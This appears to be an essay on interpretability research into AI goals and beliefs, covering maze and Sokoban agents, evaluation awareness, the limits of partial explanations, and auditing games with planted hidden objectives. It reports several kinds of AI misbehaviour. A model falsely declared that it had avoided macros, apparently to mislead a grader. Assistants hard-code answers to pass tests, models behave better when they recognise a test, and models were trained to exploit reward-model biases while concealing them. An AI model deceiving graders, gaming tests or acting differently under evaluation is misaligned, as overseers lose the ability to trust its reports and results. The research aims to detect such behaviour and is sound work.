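Beliefs and goals can have the same content, so researchers have to tell them apart by what they do. Chalmers uses a principle from the philosophy of mind that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. *High-level interpretability* (Colognese, 2023) defines an objective similarly, but with detection in mind, as the criterion a system's internal action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to the target outcome.

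By either definition, even a thermostat has a goal in a thin sense. Suppose researchers open one and find two unlabelled numbers, 60 and 70. The heating stays on as long as the first number is below the second. If they change the 60 to 75, or instead change the 70 to 55, the heating goes off. The two interventions have the same immediate effect, although the first changes the thermostat's reading of the room and the second changes the target temperature.

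Observing a thermostat under a range of conditions shows which of its two numbers is the measured temperature and which is the target. The measured temperature rises as the room warms, while the target stays the same. The room also ends up near the target whether it started cold or mild, and whether the heater burns gas or runs on electricity. A goal has this kind of role in a more complicated system. It stays the same while beliefs and available means change, and it explains why the actions change with them.

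If H2 is true, the assistant should adapt when its grader changes. If a human reviewer replaces the automated tests, the assistant should stop hard-coding answers and start writing code that impresses the reviewer. An assistant with only a habit of hard-coding answers would not adapt this way.

This role doesn't require a separate part like the thermostat's setting of 70. El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) found brain activity in mice that tracked how far the animal had got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that an animal can pursue a goal by following a learned sequence, without representing the goal itself. Researchers who looked only for a stored destination in such a system would miss the goal.

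### Moving the cheese inside a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in the top-right five-by-five block of squares in a maze. In about 5,200 mazes where the cheese lay outside that block and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Using three distances in the maze, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, and nearer cheese attracted it more. They concluded that the network has more than one goal and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

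About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that roughly correspond to a map of the maze. The researchers visually inspected the channels and found 11 that were active at the cheese's location. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The network's preferred move where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

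Changing just one of 32,768 activations often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit to these channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese as well.

The channels represent the cheese's location, although Mini and colleagues describe them as representing a goal. A network that avoided cheese would need the same information, so the channels alone don't show which goal the network has. The edit in effect gave the network a false belief about where the cheese was, and the network moved as it would need to in order to reach cheese there. This response fits Chalmers's principle and is good evidence that the network uses the location to approach the cheese.

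Another of their interventions looks more like removing a desire. They ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference in activations the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector, the network was much less likely to go for the cheese. The subtraction might have removed a goal of reaching the cheese, or the information that cheese was present.

The details favour the second explanation. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect on the network's moves as deleting the cheese from the picture, though not in every maze. A vector made from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, but a loss of interest in cheese should apply wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking, which makes sense if the vector carries the information that cheese is present, because the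 network already had that information. Some of this evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from inspecting a few mazes.

The researchers also made a "top-right vector" from two versions of a maze, one altered so that its paths reached further into the top-right corner. Adding the vector drew the network to the corner, and they suggest that it raised the priority of going there. But the network can reach more of the corner in one maze than in the other, so the vector might instead carry the information that a path there exists. Subtracting it didn't make the network less likely to head for the corner, which is a little surprising under either explanation.

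### A plan in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play well without being given an explicit model of the game. They wanted to know whether it planned, which they defined as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and using them to guide what it did.

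The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with only a description of the board. Across the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow from both ends, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the predicted routes became more accurate, as expected if it was using the time to plan.

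To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally chose the short one. They shifted the activations for squares on the short route towards the probe's direction for "never", and those at the start of the long route towards the probe's direction for that route's first step. They counted a success only if the agent went the long way and still solved the puzzle. In the agent's last layer, they succeeded in 98.8% of the levels about the agent's own path and 80.6% of those about a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% when they used random directions of similar size. The weakest result was for box routes in the first layer, where they succeeded in 56.2% of levels with the probe's directions and 31.5% with random ones.

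A probe could read the agent's next steps from a mere prediction of them, but changing a prediction should not change the route. The agent followed the altered pattern, so the pattern works more like an intention. However, the agent never steps onto walls, so the direction for "never" might also represent that a square is blocked. In that case, part of the intervention would have changed a belief about the board.

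The agent still got all the boxes onto the targets by a route it would not normally have chosen, which is some evidence of a goal that persists when the means change. But the researchers found the agent's representation of its route, not what makes it work towards solving the puzzle. Its training rewarded solving puzzles, so an agent whose goal was to get the boxes onto the targets would make the same plans as one whose goal was the reward.

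Finding a plan would still help the developers of the invoice assistant. If they could see that the assistant was about to hard-code an answer, they could stop it without first determining what goal this would serve.

### Believing "this is a test"

Anthropic used NLAs, tools that turn an activation into text, to look for a belief that matters for safety: evaluation awareness, or a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, the NLA's descriptions showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, they showed signs of it for 26% of problems. In ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, they did so less than 1% of the time.

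These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model read the NLA's description at each one. They counted the transcript as aware if even one description suggested awareness. If the reader wrongly flags a share f of descriptions, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag a transcript without any real awareness with probability

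1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰.

With one mistake in every thousand descriptions, this comes to about 5%. The method can also miss awareness. In one test it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a very long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise using the percentages to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly or how often the model believes it is in a test.

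Some of the descriptions may reflect a concept the model represented without holding the matching belief. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work counted as showing evaluation awareness, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. In SWE-bench, some descriptions were about the task fitting the benchmark's format, which a model might recognise without believing that anyone was checking its work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar warning that probe results can reflect a prompt's format.

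Nobody can compare the descriptions with the model's true belief, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that belief. Steering the model towards "I am being tested" increased the awareness shown in the NLA's descriptions, and steering it the other way reduced it. Rewriting test questions to look like real requests also tended to reduce it, though several of the differences were too small to be reliable. These results make it fairly likely that the model sometimes recognises a test without saying so.

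When a model believes it is being tested, its test results are harder to rely on. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it so often said that it was being tested. But that belief reveals little about the model's goals. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to replace it. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail him, and the NLA's output described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

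Two models could both notice that the story was contrived and both decline to blackmail the engineer. One might decline because it would never blackmail anyone. The other might be willing to blackmail the engineer if it expected to get away with it, and decline only because it noticed that the story was contrived. Noticing could even make a well-meaning model look worse, because it might delete files that it believed were props, thinking this would harm nobody.

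Researchers can separate these motives by changing the belief and seeing whether the model acts differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who altered a model's activations and shifted its outputs towards those it gives in ordinary use. If a model started to blackmail people when researchers suppressed its belief that it was in a test, its earlier restraint would have depended on that belief. If it still refrained, that would be evidence of a better motive, provided the intervention had removed the belief.

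Even a clear change would be consistent with several goals. The model might have behaved well to avoid retraining, to please a grader, or because it treated the scenario as a role-play with an expected answer.

### Noticing or intending?

NLAs sometimes describe what looks like an aim. During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. The NLA described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader.

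Anyone could read the false declaration, but the evidence for its motive came from the NLA. Without that evidence, the declaration might have looked like a careless mistake. To confirm the motive, researchers could change the model's representation of the grader and check whether the declaration disappeared.

Timing can also help, because an intention should come before the act it guides. In another case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave this answer.

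The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. Another method supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied mainly on that result. A safety team that searched the transcript for "deception" would have found it, and might easily have mistaken the model's noticing of the mismatch for an intention to deceive.

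### How precise does a goal have to be?

Suppose researchers have established that a mouse in a maze is after something. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still go for cheese it could eat only later. We can always add a condition to the description of a goal, such as that the cheese must be yellow. If all the cheese researchers have seen the mouse pursue was yellow, their observations can't show whether being yellow is part of the goal.

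Internal evidence has the same difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. This works where cheese is the only yellow thing. They use the example to argue that the environment partly defines what a goal is, so a complete record of the mouse's internal states might not contain the goal. They also conclude that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is directed towards a goal, because the result always depends partly on the researcher's framework.

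Chalmers suggests that researchers describe a state by the part of its content that depends only on what is inside the system, which philosophers call narrow content. This might be "the clear liquid around here" for a speaker's thoughts about water, and it would be "the yellow thing" for the mouse. People could still argue about whether the mouse's goal was really cheese, but they should agree that it will walk up to a lemon. For safety, the narrow description is often more useful, because researchers can use it to predict what the system will do in an environment where the yellow thing is no longer cheese.

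A decision about safety may not need even that much detail. Colognese demonstrates a crude check on a maze-solving network that might be pursuing either cheese or a red gem. The researchers let it take one step in each of 1,500 mazes, recorded its activations, and trained probes to locate the two objects from them. If the gem had been easier to locate than the cheese, they would have shut the network down. In the middle and later layers, the probes located the cheese well, but located the gem only about as well as probes on a network with random weights. The researchers let the network continue without having to decide whether it was pursuing cheese or something yellow, and it went to the cheese.

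Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using measures like this as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Colognese's check requires researchers to already know which goals are possible. It also can't distinguish "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese", and that kind of confusion would be disastrous for a goal such as human flourishing. The check also failed for the top right corner, because every network tracked the corner whether or not it was heading there.

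A description of a system's goal can be coarse as long as the goals it groups together would lead to the same decisions. The developers of the invoice assistant may not care whether it wants the approval of this grader or of graders in general, if either goal would make it hard-code answers when the tests are sloppy. The difference would matter if they planned to replace the grader with a human reviewer, because an assistant attached to the old grader might ignore the reviewer, while one that seeks any grader's approval would start working out what the reviewer likes.

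## What can be concluded from an explanation that covers only part of a model?

The researchers who checked a maze network for an interest in cheese or a gem left nearly everything else in it unexplained. An assistant's developers would be in the same position if they found a pattern that tracks the user's request and showed that the code depends on it, because they would have explained only a small part of a very large network. That may be enough to show that a concern with the user's request influences the assistant, but it is much harder to show that nothing else does.

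### How researchers measure coverage

The usual score for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained:

FVU = E[‖x − x̂‖²] / E[‖x − x̄‖²]

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation, so a perfect SAE scores 0.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how flattering this score can be. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, a few activations are so large that 70 to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE that rebuilds this direction almost exactly gets a good score even if it does badly on everything else. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

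FVU outside the direction ≈ FVU / (1 − w).

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction from the activations before training an SAE reduced this error by about a third, which still leaves more than a fifth of that variance unexplained.

Another score, loss recovered, measures how well the model still predicts text when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstructions. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula

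(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean),

where L is the model's prediction error with the activations set to zero, with the SAE's reconstructions, or with the original activations. Zeroing a layer usually wrecks a model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the error is normally 2, rises to 12 with zeros and is 2.2 with the SAE, the score is 98%, although the model's error has grown by a tenth. The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens recovered 98.2 to 99.5% of the loss, close to the 99.7% for training on 500 million, even though small samples produced mostly different features.

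For circuits, researchers ask how much of a behaviour survives when they replace every activation outside the circuit with its average. Let m be the strength of the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (E[m(circuit)] − E[m(nothing)]) / (E[m(model)] − E[m(nothing)]),

where "nothing" means that they have averaged out the whole model. Researchers also do the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest. They call the result completeness, and here the ideal score is 0, because the rest of the model should fail without the circuit. Arora and colleagues got nearly perfect scores on both with about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", and they tested 40 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. So the scores cover one skill on a few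 templates. They are also averages, in which too strong a preference on one sentence can make up for too weak a preference on another.

An attribution graph, which diagrams the steps from a prompt to the model's next word, covers more of the model but only one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) drew these graphs by replacing parts of a model with millions of learned features. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. A replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model had an error of 11.5% and chose the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. The original had answered all of these prompts correctly, but without being very confident.

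The graph represents the missing part with "error nodes", which influence later steps but are themselves unexplained. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through features, and the other 39% started at error nodes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues roughly estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even for those prompts, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

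### Finding a goal and excluding one

Incomplete graphs can still support firm conclusions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin. The graph suggested that the model first works out that the state is Texas. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento.

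This is good evidence that a step about Texas contributes to the answer, and the researchers did not need to understand the rest of the model to obtain it. They made the swap in the real model with all its unexplained parts still running, and changing this one step was enough to change the answer. The conclusion assumes that the swap didn't activate a dormant pathway, but researchers can test that separately.

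The same graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas. It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude that the model reaches Austin only through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes on almost every prompt they examined.

For the invoice assistant, a similar swap could show that a representation of the user's request contributes to the code. It could not rule out other goals, because a separate mechanism might respond to the grader and determine the code when the tests are sloppy. To exclude such a mechanism, the developers would have to assume that nothing in the unexplained part of the assistant would ever lead it to write different code, which is very nearly the conclusion they wanted to reach.

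Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problem in a model, they would count this as only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because they might easily have missed the problem. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind recommends that researchers aim for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means gathering evidence about why a model did one particular thing instead of trying to prove that it is aligned.

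### A mechanism that acts on one input in a million

Suppose the assistant contains a mechanism that acts on one input in a million and does nothing on the others. The developers study a random sample of 10,000 inputs. The probability that none of them triggers the mechanism is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

If a mechanism acts on one in a million inputs, researchers would need to test about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it act at least once. If the assistant handles 10 million requests a day, the mechanism would act about ten times a day.

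Coverage scores would not reveal the gap either. A circuit that left out the mechanism but was otherwise perfect would agree with the full network on 99.9999% of inputs. The mechanism would also barely affect an SAE's score, even if its activations were ten times larger than usual. Variance depends on squares, so each would count a hundred times as much, but on one input in a million they would make up only about 0.01% of the total. The SAE-like replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku left 21.7% of the variance unexplained, enough to include about two thousand mechanisms of that size.

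Interpretability tools may work worst on the inputs that trigger a rare mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike typical text.

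Some hidden goals would be easier to find. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. To their surprise, the features for these biases were active in every dialogue between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant, so almost any sample of dialogues would have contained signs of the goal. Nobody knows whether goals that arise by accident are more often like this one or like the one-in-a-million mechanism.

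### Could a computer search for the mechanism?

Developers have the weights, so instead of waiting for an input that triggers the mechanism, they could search for one or for the circuit that implements the mechanism. Both searches can be extremely hard.

A neuron can compute "A and B", "A or B" or "not A", so a network can represent any logical formula. Deciding whether some input activates a particular neuron is therefore at least as hard as the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some combination of true and false values makes a formula true. Most computer scientists expect that no method solves every case of this problem quickly. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations.

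If someone finds an input that triggers the mechanism, anyone can confirm it by running the network once, but there is in general no known short way to prove that no such input exists.

Finding circuits has a similar problem. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096, but 100 neurons have 2^100 subsets, as many as there are combinations of the 100 yes-or-no inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether better methods could avoid testing every subset. They proved that many versions of circuit finding are intractable for simple layered networks, and that some remain intractable even if an approximate answer is good enough. They also found that some more modest questions about circuits are tractable.

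These hardness results are about the worst case. Engineers routinely solve large satisfiability problems because the ones they meet tend to have helpful structure, and trained networks may have it too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites the hardness results but still pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The proofs about networks that combine card shuffles show that guarantees are possible for very small networks. But anyone who hopes to rule out a hidden goal by searching an entire language model is relying on the search being much easier than the worst case.

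### Does safety require understanding the whole model?

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that a comprehensive explanation is needed when the stakes are high. They criticise a "divide-and-conquer" approach in which researchers use separate tools to answer separate questions, such as which part of a picture most influenced a decision. Testing can't cover every input, so to predict how a system will behave in new situations, people need to know how its parts work together as a whole. They accept that a less comprehensive explanation may be enough when the stakes are low.

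The main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the picture would not explain why it affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers found the explanation inside the model, where some neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

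The example shows the value of looking inside a model, but it doesn't quite support the need for a holistic explanation. Nobody understood CLIP as a whole, yet researchers explained the failure, and could predict others like it, from one fact about some of its neurons. They would need a holistic explanation to support a different claim, that CLIP has no other weaknesses of this kind.

Some hopes for interpretability depend on showing that something is absent from a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks, meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. To confirm that they had succeeded, developers would have to know that no jailbreaks remained.

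In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, says that rigorously proving a model has no deception circuits seems incredibly hard, and asks whether it would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but now expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to provide them for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough. Nanda still wants to use interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it may catch problems that the others miss.

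A reader of the post suggested that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception circuit it contains. This is clever because nobody would have to find the circuit. But another reader replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it was meant to explain. Developers would probably also lose a lot of capability at present, since the replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's next word only half the time on the test prompts.

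Another objection is that the part researchers think they understand may not be harmless. A feature's label might be slightly wrong, and the feature's exact level of activity could carry information that the label leaves out. Mechanisms that make sense individually might also do something unexpected in combination. If the assistant's one-in-a-million behaviour came from two ordinary features that are rarely active together, the part that the developers kept would still produce it.

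In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its reasons included SAE error that showed no sign of going away, and the ability of other parts of a model to compensate when researchers disable one part. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, but couldn't say what anyone could conclude from an error that was lower but still not zero. It now judges methods by whether they succeed at specific tasks.

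The team's leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Their very partial understanding of the model was enough to show that the 0% was misleading because they found misbehaviour. If the rate had stayed at 0%, they could not have concluded that the model was safe, since some of the recognition might have remained.

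Other researchers still aim for complete understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters if future systems are very different from today's. Gao also thinks the field is progressing quickly. In 2022, the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task had more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

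Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the team trained new models to have sparse connections instead of explaining an existing one. Gao also reports that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest existing tests. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has a clear way to improve, but it also shows that complete understanding is far away. Goodfire is also optimistic, but grants that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

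A general theory of neural networks might not fill the gaps in a partial explanation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory to emerge that, like physics, describes broad statistics instead of every detail. They expect it to make accurate predictions about the average case, but not to provide guarantees about the worst case. Such a theory could be very successful and still fail to describe a mechanism that acts on one input in a million.

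### When a small part is enough

One reply to these worries is that developers rarely need to know everything about a model. They usually have a specific question, and the answer may depend on only a small part of the model. A reader of Gao's post objects that to be certain of even one answer, someone has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would change it.

The objection is weak when the question is whether something is present. If the assistant has hard-coded an answer, and changing its representation of the tests makes it write a proper program instead, that representation contributed to the cheating. This would remain true even if a hidden structure elsewhere also contributed. The objection is much stronger when removing a representation has no effect, since another part of the model may have compensated.

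Understanding a small part can also be enough to rule something out, if it could only happen through that part. If the developers keep all information about the tests from the assistant until it has submitted its code, no mechanism inside it can respond to how sloppy those particular tests are. The developers can know this without understanding the assistant at all. The assistant could still guess that tests are generally sloppy, so this doesn't fully rule out H2.

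When an explanation covers only part of a model, developers can still rule out a mechanism that acts often. If they check 10,000 random inputs and find no sign of it, they can be 95% confident that it acts on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000, provided that they would have recognised it and that the inputs resemble those in real use. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how much harm one action could do. Occasionally missorting an invoice is tolerable, but disabling oversight even once may not be.

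Developers who suspect a particular trigger can learn much more by writing requests that contain it than by sampling requests at random. Suppose the assistant cheats on 1% of requests with sloppy tests, and such requests are rare. A random sample might contain none of them, but if the developers write 500 such requests themselves, they have a more than 99% chance of seeing the assistant cheat at least once. This method doesn't help with triggers that nobody has thought of.

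Probes can help with unforeseen triggers because they use little enough computation to run on every request while the assistant is in use, so developers don't need to find the rare input in advance. But if a probe raises a false alarm on one request in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case of the one-in-a-million mechanism. Google DeepMind therefore suggests using probes as a first filter, then investigating whatever they flag with slower, more resource-intensive methods. Even then, the probe has to detect the mechanism when it acts, and the probe's developers may never have seen an example.

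## How well have researchers read planted goals out of models?

Developers who have never seen a model with a hidden goal can train one. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular goal or behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find out. The first team knows what it planted, so it can mark the investigators' answers. Researchers have run several such games, some with people as investigators and some with AI agents.

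### A model that wants high scores

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers planted a version of the goal described by H2, the hypothesis that an assistant aims to score well with its grader. The grader was a reward model, which scores answers by imitating human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

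The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 errors in reward models and held back another five to check whether it had learned a goal or just 47 habits. It exploited those five as well. The 52 behaviours are connected only by the model's belief that reward models like them, so the researchers concluded that it was trying to get a high score. At first the model readily admitted this, which would have made the goal too easy to find. They therefore also trained it never to give the reason for its odd behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

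Four teams then investigated the model. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team had no data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To be correct, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors. Every team succeeded except the one without the data.

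The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model what it knew about them. The fastest team succeeded with one researcher working for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features until one led to the documents describing the errors.

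Anthropic's researchers were astonished, because the SAE seemed to have extracted something the model was hiding. Then they entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, and found the same documents just as easily. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems misbehaving, so a search can connect them without using the model's activations.

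The SAE was more useful when the researchers started from the chocolate omelette. When they searched the training data for similar recipes, they found only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is better evidence for the SAE than the 90-minute win, since nothing in an omelette recipe hints at reward models.

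Only four teams took part, so the one team's failure may have had causes other than the missing data, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. Anthropic also notes that a real hidden goal may not come with a small set of documents that explains it.

### Playing without the training data

AI agents can play the same game repeatedly because each run starts afresh, whereas people know the answer after the first time. When Anthropic gave the game to an agent that could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools, it won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents.

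The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about reward-model errors. The SAE might therefore have been a complicated way to search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this possibility in 2026 by training an SAE and an NLA, which turns activations into text, only on generic data. Their investigator agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it lacked knowledge of the original game.

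Anthropic reports that, without the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15% of runs, while agents without one found it in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. Some described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting it to the other behaviours.

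This is a real advance on the earlier tools, although roughly six out of seven runs still failed. Repeating the audit would help. If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

But someone would still have to recognise the right report among eight or nine wrong ones.

The NLA had some help that an auditor might lack. It started as a copy of the model being studied, so it had already learned from the documents about reward models before its own training began. It might have drawn on that memory to explain a chocolate omelette, even if the activation contained nothing about reward models. However, an NLA that read a later layer often mentioned the individual biases but never reward models, and earlier work with SAEs had also found no reward-model features in later layers. An NLA that relied only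 on memory would be less likely to vary by layer. But the same result shows that success depends heavily on the choice of layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose theirs because other researchers had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.

Claude Opus 4.6 marked the reports. A report counted as a success if it established that the audited model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. An earlier marking scheme had given too little credit for evidence from the model's internals, so the researchers changed it and adjusted the new one until it agreed with their own marks on 22 reports. A successful report shows what the model knows, but a model that had read about the biases and never learned to exploit them would know the same things. Auditing such a model would be a useful control,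 because it would show how often the NLA produces the same descriptions when the goal is absent.

Training data still made the game much easier when agents searched the right part of it. The designers of the original game had put the incriminating documents, which described a fictitious Oxford study, in the data for the first stage of training. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search only this stage, the agents often typed "reward model" and found the study almost at once. For them, an NLA was close to a distraction. Agents with data from every stage did worse, apparently because they assumed that the problem had started later and searched there. An NLA helped these agents.

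### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool might do well on one model for reasons that don't apply to others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and presenting hard-coded answers to impossible programming problems as complete solutions.

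Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a tougher method. Before this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The tougher method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

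The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. This rule is generous, because the auditor of a real model would have nobody to tell them which guess to believe. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

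With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, or about 37% by the figure in the researchers' earlier summary. The three best tools all exceeded 50% without looking inside the model:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format: 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply: 53.2%.
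- Prefilling, in which the model has to continue an answer that someone else has started: 51.6%.

In each case, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the results. When the agent used the same techniques without a helper, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

User sampling was particularly good at exposing a model that praises the work of Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. When the model had to write messages as a user, it often wrote as an Anthropic employee, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With the milder training against confession, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. None of the tools that look inside the model helped.

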